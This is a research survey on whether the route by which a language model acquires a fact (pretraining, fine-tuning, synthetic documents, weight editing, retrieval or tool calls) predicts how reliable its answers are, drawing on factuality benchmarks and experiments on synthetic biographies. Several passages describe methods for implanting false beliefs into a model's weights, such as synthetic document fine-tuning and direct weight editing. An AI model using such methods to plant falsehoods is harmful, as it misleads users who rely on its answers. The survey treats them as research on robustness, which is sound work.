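# Does the Way a Language Model Acquired a Fact Predict How Reliable It Is?

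## What counts as a route and what counts as reliable

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that might come next, adds one of them to the text, and repeats. The model's weights and its context determine these probabilities. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and the context is the text available to the model when it answers. A fact in an answer can come from either the weights or the context, and the way it got there is its route.

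A language model can get a fact from a web search or from a company's own training run, among other routes. Researchers have compared routes often enough to test whether the route alone shows how far to trust an answer. But they use "reliable" to mean several different things, and facts that arrive by different routes tend to differ in other ways too. Their numbers mean little until it is clear which meaning a study uses and how else its facts differ.

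The fact that a typical cake bakes at 350°F can serve as an example for all the routes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a false version, 450°F, in *Believe It or Not* to test how firmly a model holds claims that researchers put into it.

### Routes through the weights

Most of what a model can state comes from pretraining. Pretraining goes through an enormous body of text and, at each token, adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over all the tokens. The model learns the cake temperature because many recipes contain some version of "preheat the oven to 350°F", not because anyone presents it as a fact to learn. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete run of this kind, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. Researchers call what a model can state from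 its weights alone parametric knowledge, or memory. A closed-book question is one that the model must answer from this knowledge alone.

Continued pretraining repeats the pretraining procedure later, on a smaller set of plain documents. A bakery chain might run it on its staff handbook. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, ran it on 117 news articles, which is tiny by pretraining standards. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), a similar method, researchers generate thousands of documents that all present a chosen claim as true, then train the model on them. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 such documents for each false fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

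Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with target answers, such as "How hot should the oven be for a sponge cake?" with "350°F". Developers use it mainly to teach a model how to behave, for instance how to follow instructions, but the model's weights can also store any fact in the target answers.

Model editing skips the documents and changes selected weights directly. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat one middle layer of the network as a lookup table, where a vector standing for the subject (the key) goes in and a vector carrying its properties (the value) comes out. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, they first compute the key k* by averaging the layer's activity at the end of the name "Space Needle" over a set of random lead-ins. Then they search for a value v* that makes the model complete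 the sentence with "Paris" while barely changing how it continues "Space Needle is a". Finally they replace the layer's weight matrix W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

where C summarises the keys the layer normally receives and Λ is proportional to the gap between the new value and the layer's old output. This is the smallest change, in the least-squares sense, that makes Ŵk* equal v*. The cake version, which Slocum and colleagues made with a later editor called AlphaEdit, swaps 350°F for 450°F after "The optimal temperature for cake baking is".

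### Routes through the context

The remaining routes don't change the weights. The simplest is to write the fact into the prompt, either as a plain statement or as worked examples. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method that adds worked examples, so the prompt P becomes P* = P + ⟨d₁, …, dₘ⟩, where each d is a short demonstration. Some demonstrations cover related facts that should not change. For example, a prompt that resets the cake temperature might also include an example about bread.

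Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates the choice of text. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each into a vector. When a question x comes in, the system turns it into a vector as well, finds the passages z whose vectors match it best, and joins each one to the question before the model answers. In one version, the probability of an answer y is then a weighted average over the top passages:

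p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

so a passage counts for more the better it matches. Most current systems simply paste the best few passages into the prompt together.

In a tool call, a fact reaches the model through another program. According to Aalto University's *Function Calling and Tool Schemas*, the application first sends the model a list of tools with their names, descriptions and parameters. The model responds with a request to use one. The application, not the model, then checks the request, runs the function and sends the result back into the conversation. For the cake, the tool might be a search engine or a recipe database. Its output, called the tool return, is more text in the context.

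Facts stored in a model's weights persist across all users and conversations, unlike facts in the context, which last only as long as that text is present.

These routes overlap. A model given retrieved text can still answer from memory. On one standard question set, the system of Lewis and colleagues answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. Olmo 3 has a "midtraining" phase of 100 billion tokens between pretraining and fine-tuning, and Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data in it, so a fact learned then does not belong clearly to either stage. Facts can also change route. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) has a model read retrieved evidence, then trains an add-on memory to reproduce the evidence's effect on the model's predictions, so the passage no longer has to be retrieved. *Search From the Start* (2026) describes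 a model that learns to issue search queries during pretraining.

### What "reliable" can mean

The simplest measure of reliability is correct recall, which means asking the model questions and counting the right answers. But this can miss facts that are stored in the weights. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that a model trained on a text may fail to recall its facts, particularly those that come late in the text, unless the prompt includes the text that originally preceded them.

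A second measure is whether the model still uses the fact where it should when the question changes. Editing researchers call this generality. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as giving consistent answers to paraphrases and to questions whose answer logically depends on the fact. (In that literature, "reliability" means only recall on the exact question, which is much narrower than the everyday sense.) Slocum and colleagues test generality with tasks where the baking temperature matters but isn't mentioned, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating the equipment maintenance budget of bakeries.

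The third measure is resistance to challenge. Slocum and colleagues test it by telling the model that it was trained on something false and should answer from first principles, or by having a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Models given a false temperature of 450°F in their prompt used it in related tasks about as well as models trained on synthetic documents but, unlike them, often gave it up under pressure. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) describes a similar weakness in edited facts, which are prone to slip back to the earlier answer under interference. Resistance is only worth having when the fact is true.

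Then there is admitting ignorance. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 closed-book questions to models and told them to abstain when unsure. With c correct answers, p partly correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, they compute

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The second figure, the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. GPT-5, on its high setting, had 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. GPT-5 therefore gave a wrong answer to about 49% of all the questions, and Haiku to about 22%. Which model is more reliable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

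A route can also damage other facts. An edit to the cake temperature should not change the model's answers about bread. Meng and colleagues call this specificity and test it by asking the edited model about something unrelated. Training can do broader harm, since fine-tuning on new facts can encourage hallucination, as Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note in *HalluLens*. Context routes cannot harm the weights, but the added text can still make other answers worse while it is in the context. When Abonizio and colleagues put retrieved news in front of questions from seven unrelated benchmarks, scores fell further than under every training method they tried except one. That is a harsh test, since a sensible system would not retrieve world news for a common-sense question, but many systems retrieve on every query.

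When a model uses an outside source, its answer can be scored against the source or against the world. Suppose a retrieved page gives 450°F when the correct figure is 350°F. An answer of 450°F is faithful to the page but false, while 350°F is true but unfaithful. Bang and colleagues describe a case in which a document lists Cape Town as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, the user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. Paris did host the 2024 Games, but they count the answer as a hallucination because it contradicts the input.

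The two scores fit together in a simple way. Let s be the share of questions on which the source is right, f the chance of a correct answer when it is right, and m the chance of a correct answer when it is wrong. Then

P(correct) = s·f + (1 − s)·m

A model that always copies its source has f = 1 and m = 0, so it is exactly as accurate as that source. Deferring to wrong tool results gives a low m.

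### The route and what travels with it

P(correct | route) is the chance that an answer is right, given the route by which the model acquired the fact behind it. "Correct" can stand for success on any of the measures above. The first question is whether P(correct | route) differs between routes. The second is whether the difference remains among facts with equally accurate sources, the same exposure (how often, and in how many wordings, the model encountered the fact) and the same prior familiarity (how well the fact fits what the model had already learned).

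An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose models recall 95% of often-stated facts and 40% of rarely stated ones, regardless of route. Suppose also that 80% of pretrained facts are often stated, but only 20% of fine-tuned ones are.

| Invented figures | Often stated (95% recalled) | Rarely stated (40% recalled) | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained facts | 80% of facts | 20% of facts | 84% |
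| Fine-tuned facts | 20% of facts | 80% of facts | 51% |

The averages are 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84% for pretrained facts and 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 40 = 51% for fine-tuned facts. The gap is 33 points, even though the route itself has no effect. Someone who knew only the route would still be right to trust the pretrained answer more, because it is more likely to be correct. But moving a rare fact from fine-tuning into pretraining, without stating it more often, would leave it at 40%.

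The mix of often and rarely stated facts can also hide an effect. Suppose, changing the invented numbers, that fine-tuning lowers accuracy by ten points on every fact, to 85% for often-stated facts and 30% for rarely stated ones. If 80% of fine-tuned facts but only half of pretrained facts are often stated, fine-tuned facts score 74% overall and pretrained facts 67.5%, so the worse route looks better.

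Real experiments have this problem, and there is direct evidence that factors varying with the route, such as exposure and familiarity, affect reliability. Two studies each held the route fixed, so the route cannot explain the differences they found. For exposure, Abonizio and colleagues used continued pretraining on their 117 articles throughout and varied only the number of reworded copies. With the two rewording methods that worked, accuracy on questions about the news rose steadily with the number of copies. For familiarity, Slocum and colleagues found that SDF implants plausible falsehoods firmly, but that falsehoods contradicting basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, tend not to hold up under scrutiny.

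A route can also include practice at the test. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared routes on multiple-choice questions about events of 2024 that were not in its models' pretraining data. Mistral-7B scored 28% on its own, 32% after continued pretraining, 65% with retrieval and 81% after SFT. But the SFT model was trained on multiple-choice questions, which another AI model had written from the same event descriptions as the test questions, and it had an output layer built for picking an option. The continued-pretraining model was trained on plain text and got no practice at such questions. Some of the 49-point gap between the two may be due to the route, but the design gives no way to tell how much.

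Exposure is also hard to equalise between weights and context. A retrieved passage needs to appear only once, right before the question, while the same passage may need twenty rewordings in training before the model can answer from it. It is unclear whether one reading in the prompt and twenty in training should count as equal exposure. Comparisons within the weights, or within the context, avoid this problem and support firmer conclusions about the route itself.

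## The same models answering from memory, search and supplied documents

Memory, search and supplied documents are easier to compare when the same models are tested on all three, since otherwise a better score may just come from a better model. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 commercial models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI this way. The benchmark has one question set for memory (Parametric), one for web search (Search), one for long answers based on a supplied document (Grounding), and a fourth about images. Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions, runs the tests and keeps part of each set private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

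### The three question sets

Parametric consists of 2,104 short questions, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). Cheng and colleagues started from questions that many users had shown interest in and picked the least common topics among them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a provisional answer to each question using search, and the researchers kept a question only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported that answer. They then tested five open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) without search and kept only the questions that all five got wrong. Three human annotators checked every answer and corrected or threw out the faulty ones.

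The Wikipedia rule exists because nearly all developers are thought to train on Wikipedia. A model that misses one of these questions has probably failed to recall something in its training data, though the rule does not control for how often the fact appeared there.

The 1,884 Search questions usually take several steps. About half of them began as simple questions about obscure subjects. Software made these harder by replacing a name with a description, so that "the birthplace of John Lennon" might become "the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse". Others require facts from several Wikipedia articles, or several links in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things and how they relate. People wrote another 328, aiming for questions that the first page of search results would not answer. Three raters had to agree that each answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change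 within five years. Finally, Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. All 15 models used the same search engine, Brave.

Grounding has 1,719 examples, according to Google DeepMind (2024), which built the first version. Each example contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as summarising it or answering a question about it, and an instruction to use only the document. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, grade each response. A response counts as inaccurate if it makes a single unsupported claim or is evasive, for instance by describing the causes of the Great Depression only as "many". A model's score is the average of the two graders' verdicts.

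### Scores by route

These are the scores from December 2025, as percentages, in order of the Parametric result.

| Model | Parametric | Search | Search minus Parametric | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 7.4 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 0.7 | 74.2 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 16.7 | 54.7 |
| o3 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 17.7 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 21.9 | 69.6 |
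| GPT-4.1 | 51.5 | 64.6 | 13.1 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2 | 62.4 | 19.2 | 50.0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33.2 | 65.0 | 31.8 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 | 60.0 | 29.3 | 69.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 | 42.6 | 62.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 29.0 | 74.5 | 45.5 | 61.8 |
| o4 mini | 20.5 | 66.2 | 45.7 | 29.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.4 | 66.3 | 45.9 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 | 51.9 | 58.3 |
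| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8 | 67.3 | 51.5 | 43.1 |

(For Claude 4.5 Sonnet on Search, Cheng and colleagues give 74.5 in their main results but 69.8 in a more detailed breakdown.)

Every model scored higher on Search than on Parametric, although the difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro is well within the margin of error, which is about two points either way on each score. The scores are also much closer together on Search, with 24 points between best and worst, compared with 61 on Parametric. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast recalled very little on Parametric but did about as well as much larger models when they could search.

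How well a model answers from memory only weakly predicts how well it answers with search. Across the 15 models, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.5, and it drops to about 0.3 without Gemini 3 Pro, which came first on both. The ranking on Grounding is different again. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest Search score and the second-highest Grounding score, while o3 did well on Search and was second from last on Grounding. This difference may be surprising, because search results and supplied documents both reach the model through its context.

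These accuracy figures count "I don't know" as a failure, the same as a wrong answer. That makes some models look worse than they are. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 67.6% of the Parametric questions, whereas Gemini 3 Pro declined 1.4%. Once the correct and declined answers are subtracted, GPT-5 mini was wrong on about 16% of the questions, the lowest figure of all 15 models, and Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on about 22%. Grok 4 Fast was wrong on about 70%. (A few of these may be answers that the grader could not classify.)

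Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that seemed to gain nothing from search, gave wrong answers to about 35% of the Parametric questions but only 24% of the Search ones, where it declined to answer more often. All 15 models were wrong less often on Search, where their error rates ranged from 8% to 32%.

Some newer models have since joined the leaderboard. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks such rankings, ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on both Parametric (78.9%) and Search (85.6%), and GPT-5.2 first on Grounding (76.2%). The top scores had risen by only about two points. Google and OpenAI have both released a new generation of models since then, so current models can do better than even the March figures show.

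### Why the gap is not the effect of search

The two scores compared in the "Search minus Parametric" column come from different questions, so the difference between them does not measure how much search adds. The selection rules also affect the scores in ways that are easy to miss.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap of 0.7 points in the table is no evidence that search was useless to it. The provisional answer key for Parametric was this model's own output with search switched on, so its score with search on those questions would be close to 100%, apart from the answers that annotators corrected, against 63.2% from memory. This comparison isn't a fair measure of search either, because the annotators also threw out questions where searching had led the model to a bad answer.

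By contrast, the table probably understates how much search helped Gemini 2.5 Flash on the Search questions. Cheng and colleagues removed every question that the model could answer from memory, so its closed-book score on the rest should be near zero. With search it scored 60.0%, a gain of about 60 points, which is twice the gap in the table.

The way the Search set was built may also have put older Gemini models at a disadvantage. Question writers had to check that Gemini 1.5 failed their questions even with search, and the researchers discarded any question combining several Wikipedia articles that a Gemini model with search got right. Neither check used OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. If models from one company tend to fail on the same questions, this filtering would lower the Search scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, though Gemini 3 Pro still came first.

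Grounding differs even more, because a single unsupported claim makes the whole response fail. Suppose a response makes 20 claims, and each has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are supported is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, which is close to the scores of the best models in the table. On Parametric, where each question asks for one fact, the same accuracy would give a score of 98%, an outstanding result.

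The judges add some error too. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters on 320 responses, of which the human raters considered 79% grounded. The reported precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 77% and GPT-5 64%, so the two judges' average acceptance rate was about eight points lower than the human raters'. Grounding scores also measure whether a response is faithful to the document, not whether it is true.

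### The same questions with and without search

The best comparison would ask the same questions with and without search and change nothing else. Cheng and colleagues report one such result. While building the Search set, they tried the questions with a disguised name on the Gemini models of the time. Accuracy was 30% without search and 38% with it.

Eight points is a small gain. To answer a question like this, the model must at least work out who or what the description refers to and then find the fact. A search engine helps only if the model knows what to look for next. Retrieval helped Mistral-7B far more in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, but their questions were multiple choice and their system fetched the relevant text automatically, so the model did not have to plan a search. The benefit of outside text evidently depends a lot on how hard the text is to find.

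How reliably a model answers with search also depends on the model. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Search, but only 35% fewer on Parametric, which tests memory. Both models used the same search engine. Some of the extra improvement may come from better memory, because a model can answer a Search question partly from its weights, but the larger drop in errors suggests that the newer model also got better at searching. The improvement did not come from searching more, since Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 searches per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.6. Grok 4 Fast searched the most, at 4.7 per question, and scored 67.3%.

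Together, these results suggest that search usually raises accuracy on obscure facts, at least when the pages it returns are not false. The size of the gain varies too much between models and questions for a single figure to summarize it.

### What models do when memory fails

Another risk of closed-book answering is that a model may answer even when it has nothing to recall. AA-Omniscience, a test by Jackson and colleagues at the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures this with a hallucination rate, which is the number of questions a model answered incorrectly divided by the number it did not get right, including those it did not answer.

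In the autumn of 2026 this rate varied widely among the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm reasonably describes the rate as a tendency to guess, though a model that has learned something false will also answer wrongly without guessing.

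All of these answers came from memory, so the route cannot explain why one model's rate is nearly fifteen times another's. The rate also depends on more than what a model has stored. On Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4% at its medium reasoning setting and 11% at high. The setting controls how much reasoning the model writes out before it answers. More reasoning seems to have made this model more likely to give a definite answer.

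The choice of questions also affects the rate. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon. The following month, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the test by dropping questions that were too easy or already public, adding new ones and revising those that were ambiguous or had errors. Argon's rate fell to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed, from 51% to 50%. Flawed questions may matter more for a model that rarely guesses, because correct answers wrongly marked as errors make up a larger share of its few apparent errors. Artificial Analysis does not break the change down, so this is a guess. Small differences between models on this measure deserve little weight, but a gap between 4% and 59% is far too large to dismiss.

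A model that declines to answer more often can give fewer wrong answers, but it may also give fewer correct ones. On the September version of the benchmark, Argon answered 50% of questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra 63%. Their net scores, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, were nearly the same, at 42 and 43, because Argon declined more often and gave fewer wrong answers. Argon may have lacked some of the correct answers that Astra gave, or may only have withheld them.

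Net scores have risen quickly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they were wrong almost as often as they were right. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67, on a version of the test without the easiest questions. It is also the most accurate model, with 79% correct, so it lacks few of the facts tested, but it often answers wrongly when it does lack one. The gap between its accuracy and its net score implies that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. Since it misses only 21% in total, its hallucination rate must be about 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's.

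Someone who already has an answer from a model needs a different figure, the model's accuracy when it does answer. The published scores allow an estimate if we ignore partly correct answers.

| Model | Correct, % of all questions | Wrong, % of all questions | Correct, % of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 96 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 93 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 87 |
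| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 79 |

So an answer from Argon's memory is more trustworthy than one from Fable's, even though Fable can answer far more questions. About one in five of Opus 5.5's answers is wrong.

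## Facts learned in pretraining

The models tested on the FACTS benchmark had probably seen the facts in its Parametric questions during pretraining, yet even the best model missed almost a quarter of those questions. Pretraining on a fact does not by itself make a model reliable on it. Reliability also depends heavily on how often the training text states the fact and in how many different ways.

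### How often the training text states a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured exposure to a fact by counting documents. They used software to tag the people, places and things in 2.1 terabytes of training text. For a question like "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions that had around ten such documents, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000.

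A document can mention both a question's subject and its answer without stating the fact that connects them. In a hand-checked sample of 300 such documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. The number of these documents is still a better guide to accuracy than how often the text mentions the subject or the answer separately. Among questions with fewer than five such documents, accuracy did not correlate with either of those separate counts.

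Kandpal and colleagues tested in two ways whether questions about rare facts are just harder. Human annotators, who were given the relevant Wikipedia text, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus, and another after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. This is good evidence that the documents cause the accuracy, although deleting all of them does not show how much each additional one adds.

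Counting like this takes a lot of work, and it's impossible when a developer keeps its training data private. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page instead. Its 14,000 questions, called PopQA, cover 16 types of fact from the database Wikidata, such as who directed a film. Across ten models, accuracy rose with the subject's popularity for almost every type of fact. The main exceptions were questions that a model can guess, so a correct answer about an obscure subject doesn't always show that the model knows the fact. For example, a person's name often suggests their country, and a model asked for a colour can do fairly well by answering "red".

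Larger models did better on PopQA, but mostly on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Kandpal and colleagues found that size helped more with rare facts than it did on PopQA. Even so, by extending their trend line, they estimated that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match humans on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

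### Whether larger models have closed the gap

Models far smaller than that now recall many rare facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on 1,311 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many questions in the hardest tiers ask for the research field of a little-known computer scientist and one piece of their work. Among 93 open-weight models, every tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points to the overall score. Release date made almost no difference, so a 2026 model recalls about as much as a 2023 model of the same size. GPT-5.5, whose size Li very roughly estimates at 5 trillion parameters, answered 67% of the questions in the second-hardest tier. In the hardest tier, the best models scored 22–28%, partly through lucky guesses.

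Li's method probably favours large models somewhat. Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions into tiers, and dropped any question that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. Li also counts a refusal as a miss. Claude Opus's score fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, which Li attributes mostly to the newer model refusing more often.

The effect of a subject's popularity on accuracy now varies by model. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), which tests longer pieces of writing, GPT-5 was the most accurate model at every level of popularity, while the smaller Llama and Qwen models were about twice as accurate on popular subjects as on rare ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) also reports that the effect differs by model, based on a comparison of GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout on subjects with few, some and many entries in Wikidata.

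A wrong answer can mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it stored the fact but could not recall it for that question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish these cases for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To test storage, they gave a model the original text up to just before the fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if most of the gradable answers from eight attempts at either task were correct. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two of them in the reverse direction, and the model had to pass all four.

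GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 26–34% of them directly. Popular and rare facts differed mostly in recall. The table shows this for Gemini 3 Pro, comparing facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular pages | Rare pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 points |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21 points |

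Letting the models reason before answering cut the share of facts they failed to recall to 11–12%. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the reasoning-trained models could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored, so a wrong answer given without reasoning is weak evidence that the fact is missing from the weights.

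The scoring makes the recall problem look larger than it is. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but it counts as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance on each question would pass all four only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. But even on the forward questions alone, GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had stored.

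The finding that almost everything is stored is compatible with Li's low scores on rare facts, because his rare facts were more obscure. Even the subject of an unpopular Wikipedia page is prominent compared with a researcher who has a few dozen citations. Li's questions don't distinguish facts a model never stored from facts it stored but couldn't recall. But he found that reasoning helped most in the middle tiers and not at all in the hardest one, as one would expect if the models had never stored most of the hardest facts.

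### Why a memorised fact can be out of reach

It is difficult to work out from web text why a model fails to recall a fact, because nobody knows all the ways the text states it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people. Each had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. A biography gave one sentence to each attribute, such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." The researchers had about 50 templates for each sentence, so they could state the same fact in many ways.

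Researchers pretrained a small model from scratch on biographies of a group of people. They fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people to teach it the format, then tested it on questions about the other half. The model had been trained on their biographies but not on any questions about them.

In the single-wording condition, the model read one fixed biography of each person 540 times. It then predicted the first token of each attribute in the text correctly more than 99% of the time. It could also learn the answers to practice questions about half the people, but it answered only 9.7% of questions about the other half correctly. More than half of these correct answers were birth dates, which it got right 33% of the time, probably because the birth date always came straight after the name. A model over five times larger did no better after 1,350 readings.

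Varying the biographies changed the result completely.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|
| One wording, same sentence order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One wording, one random order | 4.4% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict a person's attributes from the model's internal activity at different points in the biography. In the single-wording model, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had tied the employer to all the preceding details, learning something like "born on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT, therefore works at Meta". A question that gives only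 the name lacks most of those cues. With five wordings in random order, the surrounding sentences kept changing, so the name was the only dependable cue, and the classifiers could predict all six attributes almost perfectly as soon as it had appeared.

How reliably a model can use one fact also depends partly on how it learned other facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li added the practice questions about half the people to pretraining, alongside the single-wording biographies, accuracy on the other half rose from 9.7% to 86.6%, even though those people still had only one biography each and no questions of their own. Giving varied biographies to a subset of people, whom the researchers call celebrities, also improved answers about everyone else.

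This may explain why real models answer questions more accurately about facts that appeared in only one form in their training text. *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) took Qwen 2 1.5B, which had already been trained on ordinary text, and continued its pretraining on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Even with one document per person, the model's accuracy on questions rose along with its accuracy on the documents. Accuracy was still much higher with three paraphrases than with one.

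In the baking example, a model trained on thousands of different recipes that include "preheat the oven to 350°F" should be able to answer a direct question about the temperature. A temperature that appears in only one much-copied recipe, always after the same list of ingredients, could be hard to recall without that list. Counting copies would overestimate how reliably the model can recall it.

### How knowledge and false answers develop together

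In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues used similar biographies to track a model's factual knowledge during training. Their standard run trained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 people. The run never repeated a biography word for word, and they tested the model on each person using wordings that had not appeared in training for that person.

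The model learned in three phases. It first learned general patterns, such as which cities appear as birthplaces. Its performance then stopped improving, at the level of an ideal model that has no information about any individual. It began to learn where each person was born only after this plateau. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, probably because the model needed several biographies of the same person before it could link the details to that person.

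During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the point where the answer goes. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model while making it use the attention patterns of one that had finished the plateau, and the new model had no plateau. They conclude that the final model does not retain what it reads before this stage, so when a fact appears in training can matter, as well as how often. They only speculate that the same happens with natural text.

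Another experiment varied how often people appeared. In one run with 128,000 people, 8,000 celebrities appeared eight times as often as the rest. By the end of training, the model was confident and correct about the celebrities but only about 50% accurate on everyone else. Based on its length, training had covered roughly 89 biographies of each celebrity and 11 of each of the others. Both groups' biographies varied in wording, so the gap comes from frequency.

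Some unevenness helped overall because the plateau was shorter when a few people appeared often, but it also slowed learning about the people who appeared least. The best compromise was to train on a small group first and then on everyone equally.

As the model learned to associate names with details, it also began to make up details for names it had never seen. Zucchet and colleagues tested it on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. There were 800 possible birthplaces, so the best response to an unknown name is to give each a probability of 1/800. The model's loss on the correct city is then ln 800, or about 6.7. If it instead gives 90% to one wrong city and spreads the rest evenly, its loss rises to about 9.0. During the plateau, the model's predictions for unknown names were close to the ideal, but soon afterwards its loss on them rose above that level.

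It was less confident about these false details than about people it knew. That gives some hope of detecting them, at least in a model this simple. (The same study finds that fine-tuning on new people quickly damages what the model already knows.)

### Facts seen once

Even a model that recalled all of its training text would lack the facts missing from that text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit to derive a minimum error rate for pretrained models, extending a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023).

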